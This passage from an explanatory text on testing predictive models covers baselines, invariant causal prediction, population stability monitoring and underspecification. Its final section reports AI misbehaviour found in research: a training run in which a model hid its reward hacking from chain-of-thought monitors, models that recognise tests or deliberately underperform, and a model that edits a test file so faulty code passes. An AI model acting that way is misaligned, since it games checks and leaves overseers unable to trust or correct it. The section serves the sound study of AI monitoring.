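In the Netflix Prize, a model that ignored individual taste beat Netflix's own program, so a system could beat that program without modeling what each customer liked. For Flu Trends, the baseline of last week's official figure had about half the average error of Google's estimates.

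A system can beat the baseline for the wrong reason. In a five-year backtest, the best of 100 worthless trading rules will usually beat the stock market's long-run Sharpe ratio. The red-form rule would also have beaten the blood test.

An analyst can usually build a baseline in a few hours, so there is rarely a good reason to leave it out.

### Looking for relations that stay constant

Haavelmo's idea of autonomy suggests another test. If a set of features includes all the direct causes of an outcome, the outcome should depend on those features in the same way across environments, as long as nothing else interferes with the outcome. *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) turned this into a procedure now known as *invariant causal prediction*.

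1. Sort the data by environment, such as hospital, year or experiment. The outcome, and anything it affects, must play no part in the sorting.
2. Choose a subset of the features and fit a model that predicts the outcome from them. Start with the empty subset, which predicts the same value for everyone.
3. Test whether the relation is the same in every environment. A quick way is to fit one model to all the data, then check whether its errors have the same average and spread everywhere.
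4. Reject the subset if the differences are too large to be plausible as chance.
5. Repeat this for every possible subset, then report only the features that appear in all the subsets that were not rejected.

In an invented example, borrowers differ in whether they have a steady job and whether they repay by direct debit. Of those without a steady job, 20% default, compared with 5% of those with one. In the first period, 80% of borrowers have steady jobs, and nearly all of those choose direct debit. In the second, only 60% have steady jobs, and the bank assigns payment methods at random.

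| Features used | Default rates, first period | Default rates, second period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% overall | 11% overall | Rejected |
| Direct debit | 5.4% with, 15.4% without | 11% with, 11% without | Rejected |
| Steady job | 5% with, 20% without | 5% with, 20% without | Kept |
| Both | 5% with a steady job, 20% without, for either payment method | The same | Kept |

A steady job is the only feature in both of the subsets kept, so the procedure reports only that.

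If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a constant relation, there is at least a 95% chance that the final list contains only true causes, because a false cause can appear only if the procedure rejects the set of true causes. The guarantee assumes that the change of environment doesn't act directly on the outcome. The main version also assumes a linear relation and no unrecorded factor that affects both the features and the outcome, though Peters and colleagues discuss relaxing these conditions.

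Despite the guarantee, the procedure may miss some or all of the causes. With only one environment, it can't reject the empty subset, so the list is empty. The list would also be empty for the red forms, because half the patients were seriously ill both before and after the stationery changed. But the procedure would still reject every subset containing the form colour, which is a useful warning.

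This procedure can also reject a reliable diagnostic sign, such as a blood test result, because the sign is an effect of an illness rather than a cause. Suppose a blood test is right for 80% of seriously ill patients and 80% of other patients. If half of a hospital's patients are seriously ill, a positive result is correct 80% of the time. At a hospital where only 30% are seriously ill, a positive result is correct 63% of the time. The procedure would reject the blood test because of this difference, even though the test is right for 80% of patients at both hospitals.

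Keeping the training environments separate would have exposed the reliance on colour in the coloured-digit example, because colour predicted the wrong label more often in one environment than in the other. This test would probably have missed the asthma problem if hospitals everywhere gave patients with asthma better care.

Testing every subset of features quickly becomes impossible. The 46 features in the pneumonia data have about 70 trillion subsets. Assuming at most three causes reduces the number to 16,262, but the assumption may be wrong.

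### Monitoring the inputs

While a lender waits to learn which new borrowers default, it can check whether they resemble the people in the development data. The usual measure is the *population stability index*:

PSI = sum over groups of (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

Suppose 20% of applicants rented their homes when the lender built its scorecard and 30% do now, so the share who do not rent has fallen from 80% to 70%.

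| Group | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renters | (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30 / 0.20) | 0.041 |
| Others | (0.70 − 0.80) × ln(0.70 / 0.80) | 0.013 |
| Total | | 0.054 |

du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, give a common rule of thumb. A value below 0.10 means no substantial change, 0.10 to 0.25 a small change, and 0.25 or more a substantial one. The result of 0.054 would therefore raise no alert, although the share of renters has risen by half. It would have to reach about 34% to raise one.

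The index does not measure whether an answer still predicts the same risk of default. In the earlier example, people who had recently changed jobs made up 20% of applicants both before and after the lender stopped interviewing them, so the index was exactly zero, even though the default rate among approved job changers rose from 5% to 21%.

The lender would get a different result by calculating the index for approved borrowers. Job changers would rise from 4.8% to 20% of that group, giving an index of 0.245. This would be a good reason to investigate, but the index would be just as high if the newly approved job changers were perfectly safe.

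The choice of starting year can also affect whether the index raises an alert. Loans with low documentation made up 25% of subprime loans in 1997, 19% in 1999 and 39% in 2003. The index for 2003 is 0.20 when compared with 1999, which would raise an alert, but only 0.09 when compared with 1997, which would not.

False alarms can also occur. Du Pisanie and colleagues describe a new lender that checks everyone's credit for marketing. Every customer then has an extra inquiry on file and looks riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. The index also becomes infinite if a group disappears or a new one appears.

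Monitoring costs almost nothing and can give a warning before anyone defaults. But a low index is no reason to stop checking outcomes.

### When equally good models behave differently

The results of even a careful test on one model may not hold for another model built from the same data. D'Amour and colleagues call a method for building models *underspecified* if it can produce many models with about the same score on held-out data. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers used to start training, then determine which of these models the builders get.

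In a simple epidemic model, different parameter values can fit the same early case counts. Infections at first grow at a rate of roughly β − 1/D, where β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is the number of days they remain infectious. Growth is 0.1 a day if β is 0.3 and D is 5, and also if β is 0.15 and D is 20. But if the epidemic runs its course, about 6% of the population will be infected at the peak in the first case and 30% in the second.

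The researchers found similar differences in real data. They built 1,000 linear formulas to predict the pressure inside a person's eye from genetic variants. Each formula used a different selection of variants, since many occur together so often that one can stand in for another. All the formulas performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants whom the study classed as non-British. The correlation between the formulas' performance rankings in the two groups was only 0.135.

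They also trained 50 neural networks to classify photographs, changing only the random numbers used in training. Accuracy on ordinary held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, accuracy averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

Another experiment used ten models that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Their results varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Only 287 images came from that type of camera, but the researchers judged that the small sample was unlikely to explain the extra variation.

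Held-out scores were sometimes informative. When the team trained 30 copies of a larger image classifier and tested them on photographs of objects in unusual settings, the correlation between held-out accuracy and accuracy on these photographs was 0.47. By this rough estimate, held-out accuracy is a moderate guide to which copy will do better on them.

With underspecification, sound and unsound models score equally well on the held-out test, whereas in the red forms example the wrong rule scored better. The builders might therefore get a sound model by luck. They can improve their chances by training several models and choosing one that also does well on other tests, often without losing any accuracy.

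Testers need to check the exact model people will use, and check it again after retraining, because a readable model may depend on sound features while an equally accurate network depends on spurious ones. Training many copies to compare them takes little compute for a scorecard but can take a great deal for a large network.

### Evidence from current AI models

When a doctor typed WHY, MYCIN printed the rule it was applying. Large language models, the neural networks behind current chatbots, often write out their reasoning before they answer. This *chain of thought* is a less direct check on their reasons than MYCIN's printed rule, because the model generates the text and its answer may depend on something the text doesn't mention.

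Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended monitoring a model's chain of thought for signs that the model intends to misbehave. They called the method promising but imperfect and warned that it might be fragile, so they asked developers to consider how their decisions could affect it.

Google later reported an example of this fragility in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During training, a model may find a shortcut that earns a high score without doing the task properly, which is called *reward hacking*. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

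*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking, but signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. If those signs reflect the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it did not mention would have risen from about 11 to 46.

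In a comparable run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But it was a small training run, separate from any model Google released, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

Something similar happens when traders keep checking their rules against the same held-out prices. A test result stops being independent evidence once it influences how someone builds the system. Google cited the training run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

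Even without such a penalty, written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make monitoring harder: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at solving problems without written reasoning. Training with rewards, or on text generated by other models, could increase models' control over their written reasoning.

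OpenAI expects these trends to make more intelligent models harder to monitor, but it describes both abilities as imperfect proxies. A model that could hide its reasons will not necessarily do so.

The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. The two organisations agree on the direction, but neither result shows how often current models give misleading reasons in ordinary use.

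Testers can still change one detail of a request and see whether the answer changes, because this requires no access to the model's reasoning. But a current model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a credit scorecard could not do. In its safety report, Google assesses this possibility and whether the model deliberately underperforms.

Holding out a whole site or period is also harder when a model was trained on a large part of the internet, because outsiders can seldom tell what was in the training data.

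The AI Security Institute describes using one AI model to monitor another's actions as well as its written reasoning. If a model changes a test file so that faulty code passes, for example, the monitor can find the change even if the model doesn't mention it.
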